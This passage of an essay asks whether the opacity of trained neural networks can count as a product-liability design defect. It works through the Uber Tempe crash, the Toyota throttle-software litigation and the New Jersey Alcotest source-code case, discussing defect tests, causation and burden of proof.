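# Can the Opacity of a Trained Model Itself Be a Design Defect?

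## What counts as a design defect, and what makes a trained model opaque

Under product liability law, people injured by a product can recover money from its maker or seller. They usually have to prove that the product was defective. One way to do that is to show a design defect, which is a fault in the product's plan that makes every unit unreasonably unsafe.

Neural networks are hard to fit into this scheme. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets these numbers. A network can be opaque, meaning that even someone who has all its weights cannot explain why it produced a given output or predict what it will do with an unfamiliar input. Courts, regulators and the engineers who approve safety-critical systems have to decide whether opacity can be a defect in its own right,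 or whether it counts only as evidence of another defect, a reason to shift the burden of proof, or a breach of a specific rule.

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at 39 mph hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, found from the car's data that the software never labelled her a pedestrian. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software labelled her a vehicle. At 5.2 seconds, data from the lidar, a laser range sensor, changed the label to "other", meaning an unknown object. The label then switched between vehicle and other several times before becoming bicycle at 2.6 seconds, other at 1.5 and bicycle again at 1.2.

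Classifiers of this sort are normally trained networks. If Uber's was one, there is no better explanation for why it labeled a woman on foot a vehicle at 4.2 seconds and a bicycle at 2.6 than that its weights produced those labels. The NTSB said the system didn't label her a pedestrian because its design made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk, but this doesn't explain the particular wrong labels.

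Much else about the crash is easy to understand, and a lawyer could challenge any of it without discussing neural networks. Whenever the label changed, a written rule discarded the record of where she had been, so the software kept losing track of her direction. Another rule delayed emergency braking for one second because Uber worried about false alarms. Uber had also disabled Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system drove. The human operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, was looking down.

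### Defects and how to prove them

Hirano (平野) explains in *AI ネットワークと製造物責任* (AI Networks and Product Liability, 2018) that lawyers in the United States and Japan sort product defects into three kinds. A bicycle with a bad weld in its fork has a manufacturing defect because it departs from its design, while the other bicycles off the line are fine. If the rider's foot hits the front wheel in every tight turn, the bicycle has a design defect, and so does every other bicycle built to that design. A bicycle with neither defect may still have a warning defect, for instance if nobody tells the buyer that the carbon seatpost cracks when the clamp is too tight.

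A bad weld in a bicycle's fork is easy to judge because a court can compare the fork with the maker's own drawings. But a badly designed bicycle matches its drawings, so the American scholars Henderson and Twerski, whom Hirano quotes, concluded that a court must look outside the product for a standard. American courts mostly use one of two standards, or some mixture of them.

The risk-utility test is in section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a 1998 summary of American law by the American Law Institute that many state courts follow. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and if leaving it out makes the product not reasonably safe. As an example with invented figures, suppose a pressure cooker's lid can open under pressure, and one cooker in 20,000 scalds somebody at an average cost of $200,000,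 or $10 per cooker sold. A lock that prevents nine in ten of these injuries would save $9 per cooker. If the lock costs $3, the cooker without it is defective. If it costs $40, the cooker probably isn't. In many states the injured person has to present the alternative design, which in practice means hiring an engineer.

A judge decides whether the jury will hear that engineer. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, also called the Daubert standard, the party calling an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case.

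Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective when it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. A kitchen stool that collapses under a seated adult fails the test, and a plaintiff can prove this without proposing a better design. The test is harder to apply to unfamiliar products. According to the Restatement's commentary, again in Hirano, people's expectations about proper design are harder to discern than their expectations about manufacture. Most people have no view on how a car should combine radar and lidar data, though they may well expect it to brake for a pedestrian. Lawyers who sue chatbot companies plead both tests in case one fails, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

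Sometimes an injured person cannot identify the fault, as when a television catches fire overnight and the evidence burns. Under the malfunction doctrine in Section 3 of the Restatement, a jury may still infer a defect if the accident was of a kind that ordinarily results from one and was not solely the result of other causes. Japanese courts have reached similar results. Hirano cites a 2013 Tokyo High Court decision about a military helicopter whose engine lost power in normal use after proper maintenance. The court did not require proof of a specific defect.

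The doctrine is hard to apply to a classifier's errors, even though it seems well suited to opaque products. A television that burns has plainly malfunctioned, but a classifier that is right 99 times in 100 will still make errors when it works exactly as well as its maker promised. It is therefore not obvious that a single wrong label is the kind of event that ordinarily comes from a defect.

Negligence, which is older, concerns what the maker did. A maker is negligent if it fails to take due care, meaning the precautions a reasonable maker would take. The opening case in Open Casebook's *Products Liability* is MacPherson v. Buick, from 1916. A car collapsed with its owner inside because the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled. Buick had bought the wheel from another firm and had not inspected it, although there was evidence that a reasonable inspection would have found the bad wood. Judge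 Cardozo of New York's highest court held that Buick owed the owner a duty of care, even though he had bought the car from a dealer. Cardozo also discussed an exploding coffee urn, an object that is harmless by nature but dangerous if made carelessly.

A negligence case is formally about the maker's conduct, while a defect case is about the product. A contributor to Lawfare, a publication on law and security, sees this as an advantage of product liability for AI, because a court can examine the product without first having to uncover the developer's often opaque practices. The distinction is less clear for design defects, because asking whether an alternative design was "reasonable" is very close to asking whether a reasonable maker would have used it.

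### Why there is no line of code to blame

A court can evaluate a written design rule. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes an example. Ford designed the adaptive cruise control in its 2022 Mustang Mach-E so that, above 65 mph, it does not slow down for a vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving. Early in 2024, two of these cars, both travelling at over 70 mph with hands-free driving engaged, hit stationary vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia, and three people died. The NTSB listed the drivers' inattention first among the causes, but the rule can still be disputed. Ford explained that sensors at long range mistake signs and overpasses for stopped cars, and that a sudden needless slowdown endangers the traffic behind. A jury can decide whether that reason is good enough. It could also consider whether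 the owner's manual, which did not mention the rule, should have done so.

The automatic emergency braking in the same cars, by contrast, acted only when radar and camera together gave high enough confidence that the object ahead was a hazard. Ford told the NTSB that it would not have expected enough confidence in conditions like these. Somebody can state and defend the threshold as a design choice, but that is harder to do for the confidence figure if a trained network computes it.

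A network consists of many small units in layers. Each unit takes a list of numbers x₁ to xₙ from the layer before it and computes

h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where the w's and b are weights. The last layer yields a score for each label, and the highest score wins. To train the network, engineers run labelled examples through it and measure how wrong the scores are with an error function L. The training program then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error,

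w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

with a small step size η, and repeats this a very large number of times. The engineers choose the examples, the layout of the layers, the error function and the step size. They do not choose the weights, and they never write down anything like "if the object has wheels and moves at walking pace, call it a bicycle".

Suppose the score for "bicycle" comes out at 2.31 and the score for "pedestrian" at 2.27. An engineer with the weights can print every multiplication that led to the difference of 0.04 and check each by hand. The printout accounts for the result completely, but it gives no reason that a person could accept or reject, because no single entry in it stands for wheels or for walking. Frank Ramos, a defence lawyer writing for CLM, an association of insurance and litigation professionals, calls the path from input to output "mathematically traceable but practically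 incomprehensible", which is about right. The model is also hard to repair. Unlike Ford's 65 mph rule, which a programmer can delete, the rule that classified a woman as a vehicle isn't stored in any one place, and retraining the network to fix that mistake may disturb its behaviour somewhere else.

Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, traces opacity to two sources. Deep networks spread a decision over thousands of units, and some simpler methods, such as support vector machines, find geometric patterns in spaces with too many dimensions for people to picture. Bathaee also separates strong black boxes, about which people can learn nothing useful, from weak ones, which can be probed to get a rough ranking of which inputs mattered. Few real systems are strong black boxes. Interpretability, the degree to which people can work out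 from a model's internals what it computes and why, varies from model to model and has grown as methods for studying models have improved. A court that called opacity a defect would therefore have to decide how much opacity makes a design defective.

It is also unclear which kind of defect a network's error would be. McCarter & English's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability* raises the possibility that opacity makes unexpected behaviour look more like a design defect and less like a manufacturing defect. Every copy of a trained network has the same weights, so an error appears in all of them, as a design defect would. The contrary argument is that the maker intended a classifier that recognises pedestrians and got one that sometimes does not, which sounds like a departure from the plan, as in a manufacturing defect. Injured people would find this argument attractive because they can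 prove a manufacturing defect without showing an alternative design. But every bad design falls short of what its designer intended, so the argument would turn almost all design defects into manufacturing defects.

Journalists and lawyers use "black box" for several conditions that have little to do with opacity. One is secrecy, where a company withholds code, weights, data or records that somebody could examine if it released them. In September 2026, Popa reported in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* on two deaths in crashes where Teslas stood still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla had redacted the reasons from its reports. A judge can order disclosure of such information, under seal if need be. Another condition is lack of expertise. Most jurors cannot read the source code of a braking system, but an expert can read it and tell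 them what it does. Opacity is what the best experts still cannot understand about a model after the company has disclosed everything.

Missing records also belong on the list. The Ford cars did not record whether the speed-limiting version of cruise control was on, or what speed limit the system had detected. The NTSB treated the lack of any federal requirement to record such data as a safety problem in itself. An ordinary data logger would supply the missing records, even if the network remained unreadable.

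### Four claims that sound alike

If the Tempe woman's relatives sued, their lawyer might base an argument on the fact that nobody can read the classifier. The lawyer could mean any of four things by this, and writing on AI liability tends to shift between them.

The most ambitious argument is that opacity itself is the defect. If so, the car was defective before it left the garage, and so was every other car with the same software, including those that never hit anyone. Ramos reports that plaintiffs have begun to argue this, on the ground that nobody can monitor, audit or correct a product whose decisions come with no explanation. Under section 2(b), the relatives would need to show that a readable classifier was a workable alternative that did the job about as well at a tolerable cost. Under the consumer-expectation test, they would have to persuade a jury that ordinary people expect a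 carmaker to know why its cars do what they do. People may expect that, but the test concerns how safe a product is, which is slightly different from how well its maker understands it.

A more cautious lawyer would offer opacity as evidence of a different defect, such as a classifier that cannot consistently recognize a person with a bicycle. Opacity would then help to show that Uber was careless to put such a car on a public road without knowing how it would behave. Uber could respond that its test fleet had already driven that route about 50,000 times. A jury might give that record more weight than an explanation of the model, or might discount it because so few of those trips can have included a woman crossing in the dark away from a crosswalk.

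Or the lawyer might leave open whether the car was defective and argue that opacity makes a defect so hard to prove that Uber should have to disprove it. A European directive now lets courts presume a defect in some technically complex cases. American law has no such general rule, though Ramos thinks that in front of a jury the burden shifts to the maker "practically if not legally". A 2013 federal ruling, In re Toyota Motor Corp., moved somewhat toward shifting the burden. A Camry had hit a building. The driver's lawyers blamed the throttle software, while Toyota said she had pressed the wrong pedal. Her experts could not identify a specific fault that would have opened the throttle. The judge, applying Georgia law, let the case go to a jury anyway, reasoning that because the software did not track its own failures, the absence of proof was "merely inconclusive".

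Hirano reasons from this ruling that makers of AI products may have to show that the AI was not to blame. That seems to stretch the ruling. Toyota could have built software that logged its own faults, and the judge held the missing log against the company. Uber's car did keep a log, which recorded the label at 2.6 seconds. The log in the Tempe case lacked an explanation, and Uber did not have one to record. Shifting the burden can help with secrecy, because the threat of losing gives a company a motive to disclose what it is hiding. With opacity, nobody knows the answer, so shifting the burden produces no new information and only decides who pays. There may be good arguments for making the company pay, but they concern who should bear the risk of an unexplained accident.

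Finally, opacity may breach a specific rule. American lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the refusal, so a lender whose model supplies none has a legal problem even if the refusal was sensible and harmed no one. This argument would not help the relatives in Tempe, because the NTSB found no federal safety standards for automated driving systems, and therefore none requiring explanations.

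### The causation problem

An injured person must also prove that the defect caused the injury. This is easy with the pressure cooker, because the missing lock let the lid come off and the steam escape. Opacity does not itself injure anyone. If the Uber car had used a fully readable classifier that made exactly the same mistakes, the woman would still have died. So far as the classifier was to blame, its error killed her, and a court could accept every argument about its opacity and still find that the opacity made no difference.

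To get around this, the relatives would need a longer causal argument, which Uber's lawyers could defeat by rebutting any one step. They would have to argue that a readable classifier was available and that, if Uber had used it, the engineers would have studied it closely enough to find the weakness with people pushing bicycles, seen that it was dangerous, and fixed it before March 2018.

In Tempe they would have plenty of material. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften it, the NTSB found. Volvo simulated the accident with its own emergency braking switched on and the sensors working perfectly, and in 17 of 20 variations the car missed the woman altogether; in the other three it hit her at under 10 mph. After the crash Uber changed the software so that it keeps an object's history when the label changes. Nobody had to read a single weight to see the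 need for any of these precautions. (They are awkward facts for Uber in every other respect, of course, and a sensible lawyer for the relatives would lead with them and leave opacity alone.)

Bathaee sees foreseeability as a further obstacle. Courts generally require that the injury was a reasonably foreseeable result of what the defendant did, and the makers of an opaque model may be unable to foresee what it will do. Whether the harm was foreseeable depends a good deal on how it is described. No one at Uber could have predicted the sequence of classifications vehicle, other, vehicle, other, bicycle. But failing to recognise a person in the road is an obvious risk of a self-driving car, and a court that described the harm this way would easily find it foreseeable.

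Opacity contributes more directly to an injury when someone needed to know the model's reason to catch its mistake. If a diagnostic program recommends surgery because of a smudge on the scan, a doctor who could see that reason would ignore the recommendation, so opacity removes a safeguard. Uber's operator, by contrast, needed to be watching the road, and an alarm could have helped her when the software silently began its one second of holding back the brakes. Even in medicine, the point is mostly untested. There is little case law on causation when AI tools injure patients, according to HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, and there are usually several other parties to blame, from the hospital to whoever supplied the data.

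The closest older case may be MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co., in which a car collapsed because a wheel was made of defective wood. Buick's failure to inspect the wheel mattered only because an inspection would have found the defect. A company that sells an opaque neural network is somewhat like a carmaker whose wheels nobody can inspect, and Judge Cardozo did not have to decide what such a carmaker owes its customers. The carmaker could still load a few hundred wheels until they broke and report the results.

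## Toyota's throttle software: code too tangled to test

In September 2007, Jean Bookout was driving her 2005 Toyota Camry down an exit ramp in Oklahoma with her friend Barbara Schwarz when the car would not slow down. She pulled the parking brake, and the rear tires left skid marks on the ramp, the longer one 150 feet according to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a vehicle-safety firm that followed the case. The Camry still crossed the road at the bottom and hit an embankment. Schwarz died, and Bookout spent months recovering. Toyota said Bookout had pressed the accelerator by mistake and found the brake too late. She and Schwarz's family blamed the throttle software.

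Toyota's throttle software was ordinary C code, not a neural network, and anyone with Toyota's permission could read it. But the experts in Bookout v. Toyota told the jury that the code was too tangled for anyone to test properly, and they presented this as a fault in the design. A lawyer might make a similar argument about an opaque model.

### What NASA could not rule out

The throttle is the valve that controls the engine's power by letting in air. In older Camrys, a mechanical linkage connected it to the accelerator. Starting with the 2002 model year, Toyota replaced the linkage with sensors at the pedal, a computer, and a small motor at the valve. Some owners complained that their cars accelerated by themselves, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, asked NASA's engineers whether the electronics could be responsible.

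NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011), which studied the 2005 Camry most closely, describes two ways the electronics might open the throttle without leaving a fault code. One required two precisely matched electrical faults in the pedal sensors. The other required a software malfunction in the main processor that a second, monitoring processor failed to detect. NASA's engineers searched more than 280,000 lines of code for a path to such a malfunction and found none. They concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings owners described, but added that the absence of proof "does not mean it could not occur".

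The U.S. Department of Transportation announced that the two agencies had identified no electronic cause of the dangerous incidents. Its secretary, Ray LaHood, went further and said there was "no electronic-based cause" for high-speed unintended acceleration in Toyotas, according to *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (Koopman, 2014). Philip Koopman, a professor of computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, had by then testified for Bookout.

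Her side had longer to study the code. From January 2012 Michael Barr, a consultant on embedded software (the software inside devices such as cars and pacemakers), led a team of seven engineers who read it in a secure room in Maryland. By April 2013 Barr had written a report of more than 800 pages. *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (Barr, 2013) lists several things that NASA had not had time to do, including reading the monitoring processor's code, which Toyota itself had never reviewed. NASA's engineers had also relied on incorrect information that the 2005 Camry's main memory had hardware to detect and correct errors.

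The people in that room could see everything, so secrecy was no longer the obstacle for them. The dispute was about what they could conclude from what they saw.

### From one flipped bit to an open throttle

*2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the slides for Barr's testimony, explains how the car could have accelerated. The main processor switched between 24 small programs, called tasks. The lawyers kept one task's name secret, so everybody at the trial called it Task X. It calculated how far the throttle should open and wrote the result to memory, normally every 8 milliseconds. A separate task read that number and drove the motor. Task X also ran the cruise control and many of the safeguards, and Barr called it the "kitchen-sink" task.

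The operating system kept a table of which tasks were alive, with one bit, a single 0 or 1, for each task. If the bit for Task X flipped, the system stopped running it. Radiation can flip a bit in a memory chip, and so can a software bug that writes data to the wrong place. Barr thought the Camry was exposed to this kind of bug because of its stack, a 4,096-byte area for temporary data. If the stack overflowed, the extra data could overwrite the operating system's tables, which were stored just past the end of the stack. Toyota had told NASA that the stack was never more than 41% full. Barr calculated a maximum of 94%, not counting functions that call themselves, which add more data with each call.

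When Task X died, the motor task kept reading the last throttle number and held the valve at that position, whatever the driver did with the accelerator. The corruption could also change the number, and the motor task could not distinguish a corrupted number from one produced by pressing the pedal.

Toyota had built four layers of protection against faults, and Barr found a gap in each. The software stored many important values twice so that it could compare the copies, but not the throttle number or the operating system's tables. There were five fail-safe modes, such as cutting fuel to hold down the engine speed, but all five were in Task X and stopped working if it stopped. A watchdog timer was supposed to restart the processor if the software stopped checking in. In the Camry, the hardware clock triggered the routine that checked in, so the check-ins continued whether or not Task X was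 running.

The remaining safeguard, the monitoring processor, could detect that Task X had died when the brake pedal's state changed, because the two processors' records of that state would then differ. If a driver pressed the brake after the task died, this check would close the throttle. But a driver whose foot was already on the brake, even lightly, had to lift it completely to trigger the check, while the car was speeding up. In one vehicle test with the task dead, the car went from a set speed of 68 mph to over 90, and no safeguard acted for 30 seconds.

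The brakes may not have been strong enough to compensate. An engine with a wide-open throttle stops producing the vacuum that assists the brakes, and a driver who pumps the pedal uses up what is left. According to NHTSA figures that Koopman cites, holding a car against a wide-open throttle then takes about 175 pounds of force on the pedal, instead of 15 to 44.

Barr could not say which bit had flipped in Bookout's car, or why. The software kept no record of such failures, and a restart would have cleared the problem. So he argued by elimination. Photographs showed no floor mat trapping the pedal, inspectors had found no mechanical fault, and the car should have stopped sooner if the throttle had been closed. He therefore thought it more likely than not that Task X had died.

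Barr also proposed an alternative design, in which the monitoring processor would restart the main one whenever the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing. The monitoring chip had enough spare memory and already received the necessary signals, so he put the cost per car at $0.00.

On October 24, 2013, the jury found for Bookout and Schwarz's family and awarded them $1.5 million each. According to Claims Journal's *Toyota Settles Acceleration Case After $3M Verdict* (2013), Toyota reached a confidential settlement the next day, before the jurors decided on punitive damages. They had already found that Toyota acted with reckless disregard, though not with malice, and had rejected Bookout's separate claim of deceit. The Los Angeles Times (2013) reported that no jury had previously blamed an electronic flaw for unintended acceleration in a Toyota.

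No one can say which flaw the jurors had in mind. They checked one box for product liability on the District Court of Oklahoma County's *Verdict Form*, which had no space to name a defect. They may have accepted the whole story about Task X, or been swayed by the missing safeguard. Bookout's lawyer, Graham Esdale, thought the verdict rested partly on the skid marks, which showed that she had been braking.

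### Measuring the tangle

Much of the expert evidence was about the code as a whole and did not depend on what had happened to Task X. Both experts called it spaghetti code, a programmers' term for code whose connections are hard to follow. A Toyota programmer had used nearly the same word in an internal document in October 2007.

One measure of this is the number of global variables. A global variable is a value in memory that any part of the program can read or change. If one is wrong, an engineer has to consider all the code that might have changed it. The experts said the ideal number of changeable global variables was zero. The Camry's software had more than 10,000, though the exact count depends on the tool. Many didn't need to be global. NASA's analysis found 6,971 places where the programmers could have confined a variable to a single function.

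Another measure, cyclomatic complexity, concerns the decisions inside a function. To calculate it, draw the function as a diagram with a node for each step and an arrow for each possible move from one step to the next. If there are N nodes and E arrows, the complexity is

M = E − N + 2.

Barr showed the jury a tiny function that takes two numbers, a and b. If a is greater than b, it returns a; otherwise it returns b. Its diagram has four nodes: the comparison, "return a", "return b" and the end. Two arrows lead from the comparison to the returns, and two from the returns to the end, so M = 4 − 4 + 2 = 2. For ordinary code, a shortcut is to count the yes-or-no decisions and add one. Two tests, say (5, 3) and (3, 5), are enough to run both branches.

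Each extra decision adds one to a function's complexity score but can double the number of routes through it. A function with 49 such decisions in a row has a score of 50 and 2⁴⁹ possible routes, or about 563 trillion. Trying them all at a million tests a second would take 18 years. Testers rarely attempt this and usually run each branch at least once instead. Still, the number of routes may explain why engineers call a function "untestable" when it scores above 50. The Camry had 67 functions above that threshold. Barr said the throttle angle function scored over 100, which made it "unmaintainable", meaning that fixing one bug in it is likely to create another. Koopman gives its score as 146. The function was 1,300 lines long, and Toyota had no plan for testing it as a unit.

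These labels are rules of thumb. A function that only looks up 60 error codes one after another would also score above 50, yet a beginner could check it. The function that decides how far the throttle opens is unlikely to be that simple, but its score alone does not prove that it contains a dangerous mistake.

The experts also checked the code against the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association's (MISRA) published rules for writing C in cars, one of which forbids functions that call themselves. NASA's engineers checked 35 of the rules and counted 7,134 violations. Barr checked the full set and counted more than 80,000. Toyota had its own coding rules, only 11 of which came from MISRA. By Barr's count, its programmers had violated at least 32% of the in-house rules. Toyota told NASA that its rules were older than MISRA's, which first appeared in 1998. MISRA's rules were also voluntary,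 and American law required no certification of car software.

These violations are better evidence about Toyota's care than about the crash. Koopman cites Toyota data from infotainment software suggesting one major bug for every 30 rule violations. At that rate the Camry's engine computer would have had about 2,700 major bugs, which is hard to believe when it worked well enough in most cars. NASA was more careful in its software appendix. It listed Toyota rules that the programmers often broke, including a limit on the length of variable names, and remarked that a violation "does not automatically imply risk". Still, jurors who cannot follow C can understand that a company wrote rules for its programmers and did not enforce them.

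### Condemning a design without finding the bug

Koopman studied Toyota's engineering process and much other material, but did not read the source code. He told the jury that five or ten global variables would be fine but 10,000 were unsafe. He said he didn't "need to see all 10,000 global variables" to know that there was a problem.

This could be a prediction that the Camry's code probably contained dangerous bugs, because code with so many hidden connections usually does. On that reading, the tangle is evidence of some other defect that nobody has found, and a jury can weigh it like any other evidence.

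But Koopman seems to have made the stronger claim that untestability is itself the defect. In his view, it matters that the software could open the throttle fully, whether or not it contained a bug that would make it do so. The maker of such a system has to be able to show that it is safe. If the code is too tangled for anyone to show this, the design is unacceptable, even if by luck it contains no serious bug.

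A good argument for this position is that testing cars cannot substitute for testing the code. Toyota's system-level tests covered about 35 million miles. NASA put the reporting rate for unintended acceleration at about one case per 1.4 billion miles. If that were the true rate, Toyota could expect 0.025 cases in its tests, and would have had to run the programme 40 times to expect one. Its engineers also could not have tried every failure in a laboratory. Any combination of the 24 tasks can stop running, which gives 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, combinations, and each can occur while the car is in any of thousands of states.

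Safety engineers treat a critical system as unsafe until somebody shows otherwise, but in court the injured person has to prove that the product was defective. Showing that nobody can demonstrate a product's safety doesn't prove a defect, because the product may still be safe. The rarity of a failure, which makes testing useless, also helps Toyota under the risk-utility test, because a danger that appears once in a billion miles is small for each car. A jury needs some estimate of the risk to weigh against the cost of a better design, and it can't get one from evidence that nobody can tell how large the risk is.

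Koopman's principle is more convincing as a precautionary rule that a maker should not let safety depend solely on software it cannot check thoroughly. He made this point too, telling the jury that a system with a single point of failure, one part whose failure can make the whole system unsafe, is "by definition unsafe". The Camry had two accelerator sensors so that one could check the other, but both signals passed through the same converter on the same chip, where a fault could produce matching but wrong readings. Separate inputs would have solved this. An engineer can find such a defect on a wiring diagram without reading any code, much as lawyers later built a case against Tesla's Autopilot without examining its networks.

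### St. John: the fault that experts did not have to find

In the federal companion case, St. John v. Toyota, the judge called the absence of a recorded software failure "merely inconclusive". In April 2009 Ida Starr St. John stopped her 2005 Camry at a stop sign outside an elementary school. She testified that it took off when she lifted her foot from the brake. It crossed the school yard and hit a brick column at the gymnasium. Judge James Selna heard the case in the Central District of California, along with other federal suits over Toyota's acceleration problems, but Georgia law governed it.

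In *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices*, Selna (2013) had to fill a gap in Georgia law to let the case go to trial without an identified fault. Georgia's courts already allowed people to prove a manufacturing defect by circumstantial evidence, for instance when a tire blowout had destroyed the piece of tire that would have shown the flaw. Selna found no published Georgia decision that clearly applied this rule to design defects, but he predicted that the state's supreme court would apply it here because Toyota's software left no trace of its own failures. A federal judge's prediction does not bind Georgia's courts, so the ruling is weaker authority than it may look.

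He applied similar reasoning to Rule 702, the rule on expert testimony. The experts were not at fault for "failing to test the untestable", so Koopman could testify about the single point of failure, and Barr could explain how dead tasks lead to unpredictable behavior. But they had to test any theory that could be tested. Barr's side had found one specific bug that could, in certain conditions, move the throttle from idle to 84 degrees. In August, Selna (2013), in *St. John v. Toyota Motor Sales, U.S.A., Inc*, had struck out Barr's report on the bug because it came too late. In October he barred every expert from discussing the bug, because one of them had testified that it was testable and nobody had tested it.

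Oddly, the jury would have heard that the software was too complex to test, but not about the one bug that fitted the accident. An expert in a later case might therefore say that as little as possible can be tested.

Selna also ruled that the experts could describe possible causes of the crash but could not testify that a software defect had caused it, because the connection was too tenuous. Barr could not tell the jury about the death of Task X, because that failure freezes the throttle in its current position. St. John's car was standing still with the engine idling, so a frozen throttle would have kept the car idling in place.

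St. John's testimony made up for much of the missing direct proof. If the jurors believed that she had not touched the accelerator, then the car had malfunctioned, and the evidence about the software made a defect a plausible reason. Her side also offered alternative designs, including a brake override that responds to the throttle's actual position. The complexity of the code thus excused the lack of direct proof and supported an inference of a defect. Selna did not hold that complexity was itself a defect, and he left the burden of proof with St. John's estate.

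He likewise held that the coding standards were relevant to whether Toyota had acted reasonably in choosing its design, and that Toyota's lawyers could point out in cross-examination that the standards were voluntary. He left open whether MISRA's rules counted as an "industry standard" under Georgia law. In September 2014 Koopman described Bookout as the only case about the throttle software's safety that had gone to trial. The remaining federal trials were on hold while Toyota settled hundreds of claims.

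### Would tidier code have saved anyone?

Toyota has never accepted that its throttle system was flawed, and some outsiders also doubt the verdict. One engineer who went through the testimony and slides, though not the source code, found the theory of causation not credible. (Several carmakers have since hired the engineer's company.)

The obvious objection to Barr's theory is the brake check. If Task X died and Bookout then pressed the brake, the monitoring processor should have closed the throttle about a fifth of a second later. The theory therefore requires that her foot was already on the brake when the task died and that she never fully released it while trying to stop. Barr replied that many people who pump their brakes don't let the pedal all the way up. That seems fair, and a driver on an exit ramp may well be braking already. But a driver who is braking normally isn't also pressing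 the accelerator, so the last throttle number should have been close to idle, and freezing it there would not make the car speed up. This difficulty kept Task X out of St. John. Barr needed the same burst of corruption to kill the task and raise the throttle number. He said this was possible, comparing memory corruption to ricocheting bullets, but it makes his account less likely than if a single flipped bit were enough.

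Clean code also would not stop radiation from flipping a bit. Koopman estimated how often such hardware faults occur. Toyota built about 430,000 Camrys a year, and if people drive each for an hour a day, that makes 157 million hours of driving a year. At 0.2 dangerous faults per million hours, one model year of Camrys would have about 31 of them annually. The safeguards would catch some, and he stressed that the numbers were approximate. But these faults would occur just as often in cars with well-written software. If one of them stopped Task X in Bookout's car, the global variables did not contribute to Schwarz's death, and rewriting the throttle function would not have saved her, though error-correcting memory or a proper watchdog might have.

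Tangled code matters more if a software bug corrupted the memory, since such code probably has more bugs. The tangle may also have hidden the weaknesses from Toyota. According to Barr, the company's calculation of stack use missed about 350 functions, and its engineers might have noticed if the program had been easier to follow. Still, a plaintiff who relies on the tangle has to show that it contributed to the crash, and the relatives in Tempe would have to show the same of an unreadable classifier. The Oklahoma verdict doesn't help, because the jurors never had to say whether they blamed the bugs or the missing safeguards.

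### From tangled code to trained networks

The evidence about testing applies even more strongly to neural networks. A grayscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each pixel, can take 256¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ different forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. No maker can test a classifier on more than a tiny fraction of them. Networks are also hard to repair, like the "unmaintainable" throttle function.

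But Toyota's code was not opaque in the sense used here. Although it was exhausting to read, a skilled team with more than a year could still work out which task set the throttle, where it stored the result and which safeguards depended on it. What counted as a malfunction was also clear. If a throttle opens when nobody is pressing the accelerator, something is wrong with the car, but a single wrong label is much weaker evidence that something is wrong with a classifier.

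The biggest difference is that Toyota had departed from known standards. Two other major carmakers used MISRA's rules. Toyota's own cars also provided a standard of sorts, since the cheaper 2005 Corolla monitored its stack while running and the 2005 Prius had a better watchdog. Bookout's experts could therefore point to what a careful maker would have done. No comparable standard defines a readable network or limits the number of weights.

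The old measures of code complexity don't work for trained networks. The code that computes one layer of a simple network needs a loop over the units, a loop over each unit's inputs, and a test that replaces negative sums with zero. Those three decisions give it a cyclomatic complexity of 4, whether the layer has ten weights or ten billion.

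## Breath-test and DNA software: what experts may inspect and tell a court

Five years before the Oklahoma verdict against Toyota, twenty drivers in New Jersey made a similar complaint about the software in a breath tester. They faced drunk-driving charges based on results from the Alcotest 7110, made by Draeger Safety Diagnostics. In New Jersey a driver whose blood alcohol reaches the legal limit is guilty on that number alone, so the machine's reading was in effect the main evidence. Under the Frye test, which is older than the Daubert standard, the prosecution could use the results only if it showed that scientists in the field generally accepted them as reliable.

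### Chun: badly written code in an accurate machine

The New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008) recounts how a retired judge, Michael Patrick King, first heard four months of testimony without the source code, which Draeger would not release. He had to rely on black-box testing, which checks the machine's answers on samples of known alcohol concentration. The machine did well, and the court saw "considerable force" in the argument that how such a device works hardly matters if its answers are consistently right. But the case raised constitutional issues, and once Draeger joined it, the court had two software firms examine the code. The court's 2007 order in *State v. Chun* limited their review to whether the software reliably analyzed, recorded and reported breath tests.

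The drivers' expert reported thousands of programming errors, an outdated style, heavy use of global variables and no recognizable design standard. Evan Levow, one of the drivers' lawyers, wrote that Draeger's own reviewers agreed the code was badly written, according to Slashdot's *Court Orders Breathalyzer Code Opened, Reveals Mess*. Draeger and the state replied that most of the reported errors were matters of taste.

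The court concentrated on whether any fault could make the machine print a wrong result. The most serious candidate was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. The Alcotest measures each breath once with infrared light and once with an electrochemical fuel cell. If the readings from two breaths disagree too much, the driver gives a third, which makes six readings, but the program had room for only four. It could therefore lose the second fuel-cell reading, and if that was the lowest valid one, it reported the next lowest instead. If the lost reading was 0.079 and the next lowest was 0.081, the machine, which drops the third decimal, would print 0.08, the legal limit, instead of 0.07.

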